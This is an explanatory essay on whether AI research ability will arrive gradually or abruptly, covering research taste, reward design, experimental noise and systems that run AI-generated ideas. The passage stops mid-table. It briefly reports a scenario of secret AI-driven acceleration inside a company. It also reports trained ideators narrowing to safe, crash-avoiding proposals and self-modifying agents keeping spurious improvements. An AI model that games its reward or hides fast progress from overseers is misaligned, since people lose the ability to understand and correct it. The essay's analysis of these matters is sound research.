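# Will AI's ability to do original research arrive gradually or abruptly?

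## What would it mean for research ability to arrive gradually or abruptly?

AI research means making artificial intelligence systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI systems, chiefly large language models, now do a growing share of it. Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Some of the companies that build them want to automate all AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

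In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would cause an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, officials and forecasters, found that observers disagreed about what is happening now. Some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see better tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

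Automated research capability is the ability to carry out a research project from choosing the question to interpreting the result, including coming up with original ideas. AI systems already have some parts of this ability and seem to lack others.

### One project, six phases

Suppose a team wants its language model to read long documents with less computation. A standard model compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a document quadruples the number of comparisons. "Sparse attention" techniques skip most of them. This is fairly ordinary work. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and one had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

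The six phases below come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading AI company.

| Phase | What the team does | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Picks this project over others that want the same staff and computers | Research taste |
| Design | Guesses which comparisons the model can skip, and plans a fair test against an unmodified model | Research taste |
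| Build | Writes the code and assembles a collection of long documents | Engineering |
| Run | Trains both models on a cluster of machines, watches for faults and restarts failed runs | Engineering |
| Analyse | Plots the scores, then works out why the new model does worse on one test | Engineering for the plots, research taste for the explanation |
| Communicate | Reports the result and advises whether the next large model should use the technique | Some of each |

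Research taste is skill at choosing fruitful directions and experiments, and at learning from their results. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test language models for it, treats it as the intuition and judgement behind a researcher's decisions. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish the typical tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, setting priorities, allocating computing power) from those of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, working on datasets).

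Some phases mix engineering with scientific judgment. Toner and colleagues class the analysis of results as engineering but leave the interpretation of unexpected results to the scientists. "Run" is mostly a matter of keeping machines healthy, but somebody must also judge whether a promising training recipe deserves a much larger and more expensive trial. Epoch AI split such tasks more finely because people disagree about the ones that call for taste. One of Owen's interviewees described a case where the two skills are hard to separate. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) implements a new method, and the method fails. A laboratory that can't tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a coding mistake will throw away good ideas.

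Researchers spend little of their working day exercising taste. Owen's interviewees described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and said coding and debugging take most of the time. AI can therefore take over most of the hours in a project while people still make the most important decisions. This is roughly how OpenAI works now, with people setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue. AI's engineering ability is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of the time at complex code for serving models to users. Test scores can hide the difference between engineering skill and taste because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and measure little of the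 ability to generate or rank ideas.

### How a model learns from reward

Much of language models' engineering skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a faulty program, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. An automatic check scores each attempt, giving a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices that led to success more likely and those that led to failure less likely. A model that succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts at first might succeed in 5 after some training, and later in 12.

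The method doesn't require anyone to write down how to repair a program, but it needs a way to score the result. It also needs an occasional success, because sixteen failures with the same score give the algorithm no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. Such scores are plentiful and easy to get in the Build phase, but in the Decide phase the reward would have to reflect whether the project was a wise choice, which the team may not know for months.

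### What could be abrupt

An abrupt arrival could mean a sudden jump in the ability itself. One generation of models would choose experiments no better than a novice does, and the next would match leading scientists.

A model's usefulness to a laboratory can jump even when its ability improves gradually. Suppose that checking an AI system's research plan takes as much effort as drawing one up. A system whose plans are sound 60% of the time then saves the laboratory no effort, and at 80% it may still save none. At some higher level of reliability, the staff stop checking every plan and start delegating whole projects. The last few points of reliability therefore change how the laboratory works, even though they look like any earlier gain on a chart of ability.

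Another question is how fast AI systems in general improve once laboratories can use the new AI researcher. Progress could stay steady even after a sudden gain in the researcher's usefulness, if something other than research labour is the bottleneck. It could also speed up dramatically after a gradual gain.

A steep rise in any of these is not necessarily a discontinuity, which is a jump in a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend predicts. The research group AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress. If the best chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new program beat the old record by 200, the discontinuity would be four years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the top ratings on one long-running list from 1984 to 2018 and reports no discontinuity of more than ten years. Progress was otherwise regular, with one notable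 exception in 2008, a jump of four years. Over those decades, chess programs went from losing to strong players to beating the world champion, so their progress through the human range was fairly regular.

Continuous progress in AI can still be very fast. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous one as development roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, with no single project jumping far ahead of the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but still too steep to ski. Tom Davidson, the researcher named in the title, had forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI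 that can do all of them. Progress over those years could be continuous throughout, but most governments would still find it abrupt.

How steep a curve looks also depends on the chart's horizontal axis. Forecasters often use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Suppose research taste improves by one grade with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and each tenfold increase takes two years. If AI then helps find better algorithms, and a tenfold increase takes only six months, taste improves by four grades in two years instead of one. A chart of taste over time would turn sharply upward, even though taste still improves by one grade per tenfold increase in effective compute. A shortage of chips or money could just as easily flatten the curve over time.

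This is why the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, ties its milestones to effective compute first and then works out the dates. The group objects that simpler extrapolations in calendar time leave out automated research and changes in the growth of computing power. Unlike a bend caused by those factors, a true jump in what training produces would show up when progress is plotted against effective compute as well as against calendar time.

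### How a smooth curve produces a sharp one

Suppose the sparse-attention project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on human work and 20 spent waiting for training runs to finish. AI takes over a growing share of the human work and does it in almost no time. Labour uplift is how many times faster the researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

| Share of human work that AI does | Length of project | Labour uplift | Speed of project |
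|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 days | 1× | 1× |
| 50% | 60 days | 2× | 1.7× |
| 75% | 40 days | 4× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 28 days | 10× | 3.6× |
| 95% | 24 days | 20× | 4.2× |
| 100% | 20 days | no limit | 5× |

Even if the share in the left-hand column rose by the same amount every month, labour uplift would shoot up towards the end. Uplift doubles when the share goes from nothing to 50%, and also when it goes from 90% to 95%, because both steps halve the work that remains. OpenAI expects something similar. As automation advances, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to fill more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If those tasks are the choosing and the interpreting, uplift would rise most sharply when AI acquires research taste.

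Project speed, by contrast, levels off below 5×, because faster labour does not shorten the 20 days of waiting. In the table, a project speed of 3.6× requires a tenfold labour uplift. A laboratory could therefore see an explosion in what its staff can do but a much milder acceleration, meaning the current pace of AI progress divided by its earlier pace. Confusing the two leads to serious misreadings of the evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that speeding up overall progress by some factor is a much bigger deal than making employees more productive by the same factor.

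Better research taste also shortens the waiting, because the team gets more out of each experiment, whereas better coding just starts each one sooner. If the AI's choices succeed twice as often, the team needs half as many training runs, so the 20 days of waiting become 10 and the ceiling rises from 5× to 10×. The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning. It expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as the supply of computing power for experiments becomes the limit, and it expects research taste to be the main driver of any runaway progress.

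The table leaves out feedback, in which faster research yields better AI systems that then do the research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms at an ever faster rate without extra hardware. Whether this happens depends on whether better research taste, which extracts more from each experiment, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the next two take a little over eight months and just under six. If each later doubling takes 120% as long, progress slows instead, but capability follows a smooth curve in both cases.

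### Two milestones

Forecasters need events they can date, and two from the AI Futures Project recur throughout the debate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research, with research taste that matches the best human researcher's. The test for an SAR is whether a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

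Both tests compare AI alone with people alone. A company's AI could pass the first test and the company could still employ engineers, because engineers and AI together might do better than either alone. To rule out passing by brute force, the 2025 model also limits the AC to 5% of a company's computing power and the SAR to 1%.

The SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the gap between the two milestones is largely the gap between engineering and taste. Whether research ability arrives gradually or abruptly depends in good part on how quickly AI closes that gap. A date for either milestone doesn't settle the question, because a slow rise and a fast one can reach the same milestone on the same day. Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast puts the SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, which is in itself compatible with a smooth rise.

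### Warning and time to respond

If research ability arrived gradually, models would get better at choosing experiments while people still made the final choice. Laboratories could compare the models' choices with people's, find out where the models go wrong, and build safeguards before depending on them. Governments would have evidence to examine while they wrote rules. The pace of much of this work doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Chan and colleagues observe that it already takes years to understand a new technology and develop a response to it, and that institutions may not speed up when AI does. They acknowledge that rapid progress could also spur policymakers to reform.

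If research ability arrived abruptly, people would have less time than with a gradual arrival to notice a dangerous capability, understand it and intervene, and they might have no warning or time at all. As AI took over the research, they would also have less insight into how the capability came about. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. Their workshop also concluded that new data may not settle in advance which kind of arrival to expect, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same figures differently.

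## Why is a research idea harder to reward than a piece of code?

A training algorithm can use automatic tests to check thousands of repaired programs in an hour. There are no such tests for a research idea like a new sparse attention scheme, and even a full comparison of models trained with and without it may not show whether the idea was good.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this contrast into a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A Sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

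Wei lists five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the model must be able to start a new attempt. A laboratory can restore a broken program in a moment, but it can't get back three months spent on a disappointing project.

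"Law" is a strong word for this, because Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He concedes that a benchmark without most of these properties would be unlikely to become popular, so researchers would see progress mainly on checkable tasks even if AI were improving just as fast on other tasks. The mechanism is more convincing than the track record. Quick, accurate checks allow many training updates, and each update carries a lot of information.

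People can also make a task easier to check in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. The equivalent for research is a system that automatically turns written ideas into code and runs the experiments. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. It tests ideas for training a small language model, giving each a fixed 25 minutes of training time.

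### Where feedback on ideas falls short

| | Repairing a program | Proposing a research idea |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a check | Seconds | Minutes for a very small model, weeks for a large one |
| Cost of a check | Negligible | Computing power, and often skilled labour |
| Noise | The same program nearly always gets the same result | The same training recipe scores differently each time |
| Delay before the value is clear | Little | Often months |
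| Credit assignment | The program is at fault if the tests fail | The idea, the code, the settings or luck may be responsible |
| Successes | Common enough to learn from | Rare |

Even when a research idea can be tested quickly, the results may not show whether it was worth pursuing. The sparse-attention team might have its scores within a few weeks, but whether it chose the right project also depends on how the technique behaves in a much larger model and on what the same staff and computers would have achieved on something else, which nobody observes. Small trials can mislead in either direction. One of Owen's interviewees said frontier work included methods that had never worked on small models.

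Credit assignment, or working out which decisions deserve the reward, is already hard in mathematics. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) on a competition problem, and a later version used about 23,000. If only the final answer is rewarded, the training algorithm has to spread that reward over all of the reasoning. A research project contains many such stretches of reasoning, and its outcome also depends on the code.

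Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured how much of a good result comes from the idea and how much from the particular program. They had AI agents write many independent programs for the same written ideas for improving a standard method of classifying rows of data. Accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point between faithful versions of the same idea. The programs that won the selection round later beat the baseline by 0.48 points in one set-up and 0.80 in another, but new programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. Rewarding an idea for its best program would therefore have given it too much credit. However, a few tasks account for most of the gap, and on the typical task it was only two or three hundredths of a point.

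Success in research is also rare, and each success matters more. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, Wei argues that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. He would judge a career by its best five works. Training that raises a model's average reward therefore optimizes for something slightly different, since a model can raise its average by proposing safe, minor changes.

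### Learning from consequences

Asking experts to score ideas before anyone tries them would avoid most of the expense. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this limits what AI can learn. They call it "human prejudgement" because the expert rates an action without seeing its effects. A model that learns from these ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters don't appreciate.

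Silver and Sutton propose a grounded reward instead, one that comes from the consequences of an action. A panel of cooks could rate a cake recipe by reading it, or someone could bake the cake and ask the people who eat it. The second method still uses human opinion, but those people are reporting on a cake they have eaten. Silver and Sutton also argue that an AI trained on the human reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an AI that can't do so risks becoming "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

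Silver and Sutton make a strong case for grounding, but their best example makes it look stronger than it is. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Because the checker is fast and exact, AlphaProof had nearly everything on Wei's list. Silver and Sutton expect plenty of grounded signals outside mathematics too, including costs, error rates, exam results and profits. But having many measurements doesn't guarantee that any of them will show promptly or reliably whether an idea was worth pursuing. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems. Part of their answer is to let an AI learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, so that it can connect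 early decisions with late results.

A laboratory therefore has to reward ideas based on either expert opinion, which is easy to get but may be wrong, or the results of trying them, which are harder to get. It could rely on expert opinion if that opinion predicted the results well.

### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Two linked experiments at Stanford tested this. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas, with 24 people doing both. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce bias or factual errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas, writing 4,000 candidates per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranking them. Every proposal was rewritten in the same style to hide whether a person or the model had written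 it.

Across 298 reviews, the experts rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could easily have been chance. The human ideas were generally not their writers' best. The 49 writers placed their ideas, on average, only in the top 43% of their past ideas, and 37 of them had come up with the idea on the spot.

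The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed with those picks 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 71.9% for submissions to a major AI conference, where reviewers could see finished experiments.

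In the follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each spent about 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
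|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference was not statistically significant.

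Much of the fall came from the first reviewers' assumptions. Several had written, in effect, that an idea would be exciting if it worked. Once reviewers saw results, they noticed weak baselines, high computing costs and methods that barely helped. One AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed a reviewer by promising an evaluation by native speakers of many languages. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, but excluding those six didn't change the overall finding. Luck may also have contributed a little. The 24 AI ideas had started about half a point above the first study's AI average for expected effectiveness, so some decline was likely anyway.

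These studies are outdated as evidence about AI's ability, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and they cover only prompting techniques, a narrow part of research. The finding about the reviewers is less dated. Si and colleagues found that the scores ideas received before execution mostly correlated weakly with their scores afterward, and for AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The stable averages for human ideas in the table therefore don't mean that experts could tell which of those ideas would succeed. A model trained on the pre-execution scores might have learned to propose studies that only sound impressive, and a learned judge trained to imitate those scores would predict success just as poorly.

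The follow-up also shows roughly what better evidence costs. At the study's rates of $20 an hour, a $600 completion bonus and $50 per review, each verdict cost nearly $2,900, excluding computing costs.

### How many runs a small improvement takes

Carrying out an idea doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because training the same model twice gives two different scores. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project whose researchers retrained the same model, changing only the randomness, and realised late that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

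Suppose an idea improves a model's score by half a standard deviation. The team trains several models with the idea and the same number without it, and accepts the idea if the average gain is large enough. It wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting a useless idea, and an 80% chance of accepting this one, which statisticians call 80% power. If d is the improvement in standard deviations, the number of runs needed on each side is approximately

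2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. For d = 0.5, this gives about 50 runs on each side, or 100 in all.

| Improvement, in standard deviations | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 198 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. A team that tests many ideas against one baseline can use fewer runs per idea. Once it has measured the baseline very precisely, it needs about 25 runs of each new idea to detect a gain of half a standard deviation.

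Passing the test is still weak evidence if good ideas are rare. Suppose 1 idea in 100 works and the team tests 1,000. Ten of them work, and eight of those pass. About 50 of the 990 useless ideas (5%) also pass, so only about 14% of the ideas that pass are real. Repeating the whole test on those ideas raises that to 72%, but loses one or two more of the real ones.

Reinforcement learning can use noisy scores because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out over many updates, but it needs a great many updates. If an idea and the baseline are each run once, an idea worth half a standard deviation beats the baseline 64% of the time and a useless one does so 50% of the time, so a single comparison reveals very little. If the model proposes sixteen ideas at once and 1 in 100 is good, there is an 85% chance that none of the sixteen is. Sixteen failed code repairs would all score zero, but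 sixteen useless research ideas get different scores by chance, and the algorithm reinforces whichever was luckiest.

Automated systems do mistake noise for improvement. *PACE* (2026) examined AI agents that modify themselves and keep any change that appears to raise their score. The agents kept an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, but when these were rechecked with the randomness turned off, 72% to 100% were not improvements. The weakest agent ended up almost five points less accurate. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a related problem, "champion pollution", in which a lucky result becomes the version to beat and every later comparison uses a false baseline. That system accepts a gain immediately only if it exceeds twice the measured noise, and otherwise reruns the experiment.

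Large improvements are much easier to detect. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports five-minute training runs in which halving a model's depth setting improved its score by about nine times the standard deviation, a gain that one or two runs would reveal. Noise therefore matters most once the obvious gains have been found and progress comes from many small ones. Repeating runs is also most expensive at the scale that matters most to a leading laboratory. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes retraining large language models just to measure their noise as too expensive.

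### Taste as an estimate of what an experiment will teach

Since no team can test every idea this thoroughly, it has to choose which experiments to run. An experiment's value is how much the team's expected outcome improves if it can learn the result before deciding. Suppose using sparse attention in the next large model would save $10 million if the technique works at that scale and waste $5 million if it doesn't, and the team thinks it has a 20% chance of working. Without more evidence, the team should leave it out, because using it would lose $2 million on average. A perfectly reliable experiment would let the team use the technique only if it works, so the experiment is worth 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. If the team were already 99% sure that the technique works, the same experiment would be worth only $50,000, because it would almost never change the decision.

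Researchers rarely do this calculation, and usually they couldn't fill in the numbers. Research taste can be understood as a learned estimate of the answer, which is how much an experiment will teach. On this view, a failed experiment can be an excellent choice if it rules out a direction the laboratory was about to spend a year on. A reward based only on higher scores would discourage such experiments. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) proposes guiding the search with an easily computed measure of how much each experiment advances understanding, and using a separate, protected final test to decide what counts as a discovery. No one yet knows whether such a measure can predict discoveries.

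When feedback is this scarce, a great deal depends on sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves from each example. People would need about 500 working years to produce ten thousand verdicts like those in the Stanford follow-up. Testing ten thousand ideas, each in 25 runs of 25 minutes, would take about 100,000 hours of machine time, or a little over four days on a thousand machines. A large company could afford that, so testing ideas in bulk may well teach a model good judgement about small experiments. It can't teach a model to judge decisions that play out over months in the largest models, unless judgement learned from small experiments carries over to large ones.

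People face the same shortage of feedback, and some of them acquire excellent taste. A researcher who finishes ten projects a year has only a hundred outcomes to learn from after a decade. Reading adds the results of thousands of other projects, and a mentor can explain in a minute why a plan will fail, which could take the student months to discover. Researchers also get more information from a failure than a score of zero, because they look into why it happened. So people can learn taste from scarce feedback, and AI has some advantages in doing the same. A language model has read more papers than any person could, and a developer can train one model on the experience of thousands of copies.

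Reading and mentorship are limited sources of taste, though. Published papers mostly describe what worked and leave out the projects their authors rejected. A mentor's advice is a form of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton distrust, although students can later correct it with their own results. And although people do develop taste, current training methods may not extract as much from each result as a good researcher does.

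If they can't, AI's research taste should improve unevenly. AI should get good at skills that get feedback within hours, such as designing a small experiment, well before it gets good at choosing long projects. The ability itself would then arrive gradually. The gap could close quickly if a new training method let models learn far more from each result, or if judgement gained on small experiments turned out to work on large ones.

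## Can AI learn to have better ideas by running experiments?

In the Stanford follow-up, a researcher spent about 103 hours testing a single idea. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system, built by Si and colleagues, that can run hundreds of ideas in parallel with no human labour for each one. They used it to test two ways of learning from experiments. The first shows a model the results of earlier ideas before it proposes new ones, without changing the model itself. The second trains the model with an execution reward, which comes from implementing an idea, running the experiment and scoring the result. Models using the first method found much better recipes for training AI, while the model trained with the second mostly learned to propose safe ideas.

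### From a written idea to a score

The ideator, the model that proposes research ideas, writes each idea in ordinary language with a short description of the code changes it would need. A program called the implementer sends the idea and the existing code to a language model, which writes ten versions of the change. If a version doesn't fit into the existing code, the model gets the error log and up to two chances to revise that version. The implementer passes on the first version that fits. A scheduler then works out how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) the experiment needs and assigns them when they become free, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the scores.

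Fitting into the existing code is a low bar. The program may still crash, or it may run without doing what the idea described.

Si and colleagues gave the system two tasks. The pre-training task is to improve the recipe for training a very small language model from scratch. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a set standard of text prediction in the least time on eight GPUs. During the search, each idea gets 25 minutes of training, and its score is 1 divided by the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The post-training task is to improve a reinforcement learning recipe that teaches an existing small model to solve mathematics problems, and the score is the share of held-back problems the model gets right. The ideator may propose anything from a new setting to a new architecture.

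Most ideas ran. When Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for their own ideas, over 90% of the pre-training ideas produced a valid result. The success rate depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when OpenAI's GPT-5 implemented them.

### Searching with an unchanged model

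Evolutionary search keeps the best candidates so far, makes variations on them and repeats. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this with computer programs, and Si and colleagues adapted the method to research ideas. The ideator starts with a batch of 50 ideas for the mathematics task or 80 for pre-training. In the next round, it generates half of the batch by exploiting, which means combining the strengths of ideas that beat the starting recipe. It generates the other half by exploring, which means reading a random sample of earlier ideas and proposing something completely different. Later rounds shift towards exploiting. Ten rounds produce 500 ideas for mathematics and 800 for pre-training.

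| | Mathematics problems solved | Time to train the small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best recipe from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human score of 68.8% came from the best student on a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment, while the human time of 2.1 minutes was the speedrun record in December 2025, after many contestants had improved on one another's work. The winning recipe's lead of 0.6 points over the student could be luck, because it had the highest of 500 scores on the same problems. Its gain of 21 points over the starting recipe is too large to be luck.

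Sonnet found the winning mathematics recipe in the second round. It removed two standard parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm that did more harm than good in this set-up, then tuned the settings. Opus found the best pre-training recipe by combining several changes to the architecture with tuned settings and an average of recent versions of the model. Some of the other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had not looked up.

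Feedback from experiments improved the ideas. Si and colleagues compared GPT-5's search with the same number of ideas from GPT-5 without feedback, up to 240 of each. Both did equally well at first, and the search did better as soon as GPT-5 could read earlier results. But Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus kept finding better recipes in later rounds. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may not stop improving at the same point.

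Whatever a model learns in such a search exists only in the text it reads, so the model is no better when the next project starts. Zitong Yang, one of the study's two lead authors, makes a correspondingly modest claim for the work in his thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). He presents it as a way to search more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could explore by hand.

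### Training the ideator

Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model less capable than the three that ran the search. In each round, the model wrote 128 ideas for the pre-training task, which the system ran all at once on 1,024 GPUs, or 256 ideas for the mathematics task, which it ran all at once on 256 GPUs. Any idea that failed to run scored zero.

The average score on the mathematics task rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, and the average reward on pre-training rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. Meanwhile the ideas became more alike, a sign of mode collapse, in which a trained model narrows to a few safe outputs. In the first pre-training round, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced one standard component with a similar one or averaged recent versions of the model. By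 the last round, 119 did.

Even the gain in the average is less impressive than it looks. After training, the average mathematics idea still scored well below the starting recipe's 48.0%, because ideas that failed to run counted as zero. A harmless change that always ran would have scored higher. The ideator could therefore get much more reward just by avoiding crashes, and its behaviour suggests that it learned to do so. Its written reasoning quickly got shorter during training. In the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning failed to run more often than the 30% with the shortest, probably because longer reasoning tends to produce more complicated ideas.

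*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) presents a test in which language models pick the next step for a research project. It includes this failure as a case, and two models read it differently. Claude 4.5 Opus noted that nearly all the ideas ran and chose to change the training objective. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B noted that the complex ideas ran less often and chose to build a better programmer, which the test counts as the authors' own choice. The arithmetic of the reward suggests that both readings have some merit.

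### The average and the best

Standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward. Suppose one model always proposes ideas that gain 1 point, and another proposes long shots that gain 50 points once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing. The first averages 1 point per idea and the second 0.5, so training for the average reward favours safe ideas.

A laboratory that runs 100 ideas doesn't need them all to work, because it can keep the best one. The cautious ideator's best idea is still worth 1. The chance that at least one of the bold ideator's 100 long shots pays off is

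1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so its best idea is worth about 0.63 × 50, or 32 points, on average. The bold ideator is the better choice for any laboratory that can afford three or more attempts.

GRPO, the training algorithm that Si and colleagues used, compares each idea's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes 128 ideas, half of them cautious and half bold. In just over half of such groups, none of the 64 bold ideas succeeds. The group's average reward is then 0.5, and training makes every cautious idea more likely and every bold one less likely. When a bold idea does succeed, training makes it much more likely, but over many groups bold ideas still become less likely because their average reward is lower. As the model proposes fewer of them, it also gets fewer of the successes that could reverse the trend.

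The real rewards discouraged bold ideas even more. On the pre-training task, the starting recipe's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, while the search's best recipe, with a loss of 3.141, gives 0.318. A crash gives zero. An idea as good as the best one found would therefore have to run more than 96% of the time to earn more, on average, than a harmless change. On the mathematics task, the threshold is 69%. More complicated ideas would be worth proposing if the programmer were better or if the objective gave more weight to the best results.

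The ideas from GPT-5's pre-training search show the same trade-off. Its changes to existing settings averaged a loss of 3.254, almost exactly that of the starting recipe. Its new algorithms averaged a much worse 3.894, but the best of them reached 3.170, compared with 3.195 for the best settings change. GPT-5 proposed over five times as many new algorithms, so they had more chances to produce the best result. Still, training GPT-5 to improve its average result would have steered it away from new algorithms.

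### Rewarding the best attempt

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a training method around the best result. Their system, TTT-Discover, takes one problem and trains a model on its own attempts to solve it. In place of the average reward, it maximizes

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the objective favours the top. With β at 0.1, the cautious ideator in the example scores 0.1 and the bold one 0.91, which reverses their order. As β grows, only the best attempt matters. A very large β makes early training unstable, and a small one leaves too little signal later, when improvements are tiny, so the system keeps adjusting it.

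TTT-Discover also borrows from evolutionary search by starting most attempts from an earlier solution. It chooses among these solutions based on the best result each has led to so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran TTT-Discover on GPT-OSS 120B, with 25,600 attempts at each problem and a cost of about $500. One problem came from a contest to write the fastest GPU program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds on one type of chip, and TTT-Discover's took 1,161. TTT-Discover also narrowly beat the top human scores in two past programming contests. On three mathematical problems about optimal functions and sets, it improved on AlphaEvolve's record on two and fell just short on the third. In another GPU contest, it failed to beat the best human entry.

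They then removed parts of the method and reran it on the GPU problem. A lower time is better.

| What training maximizes | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
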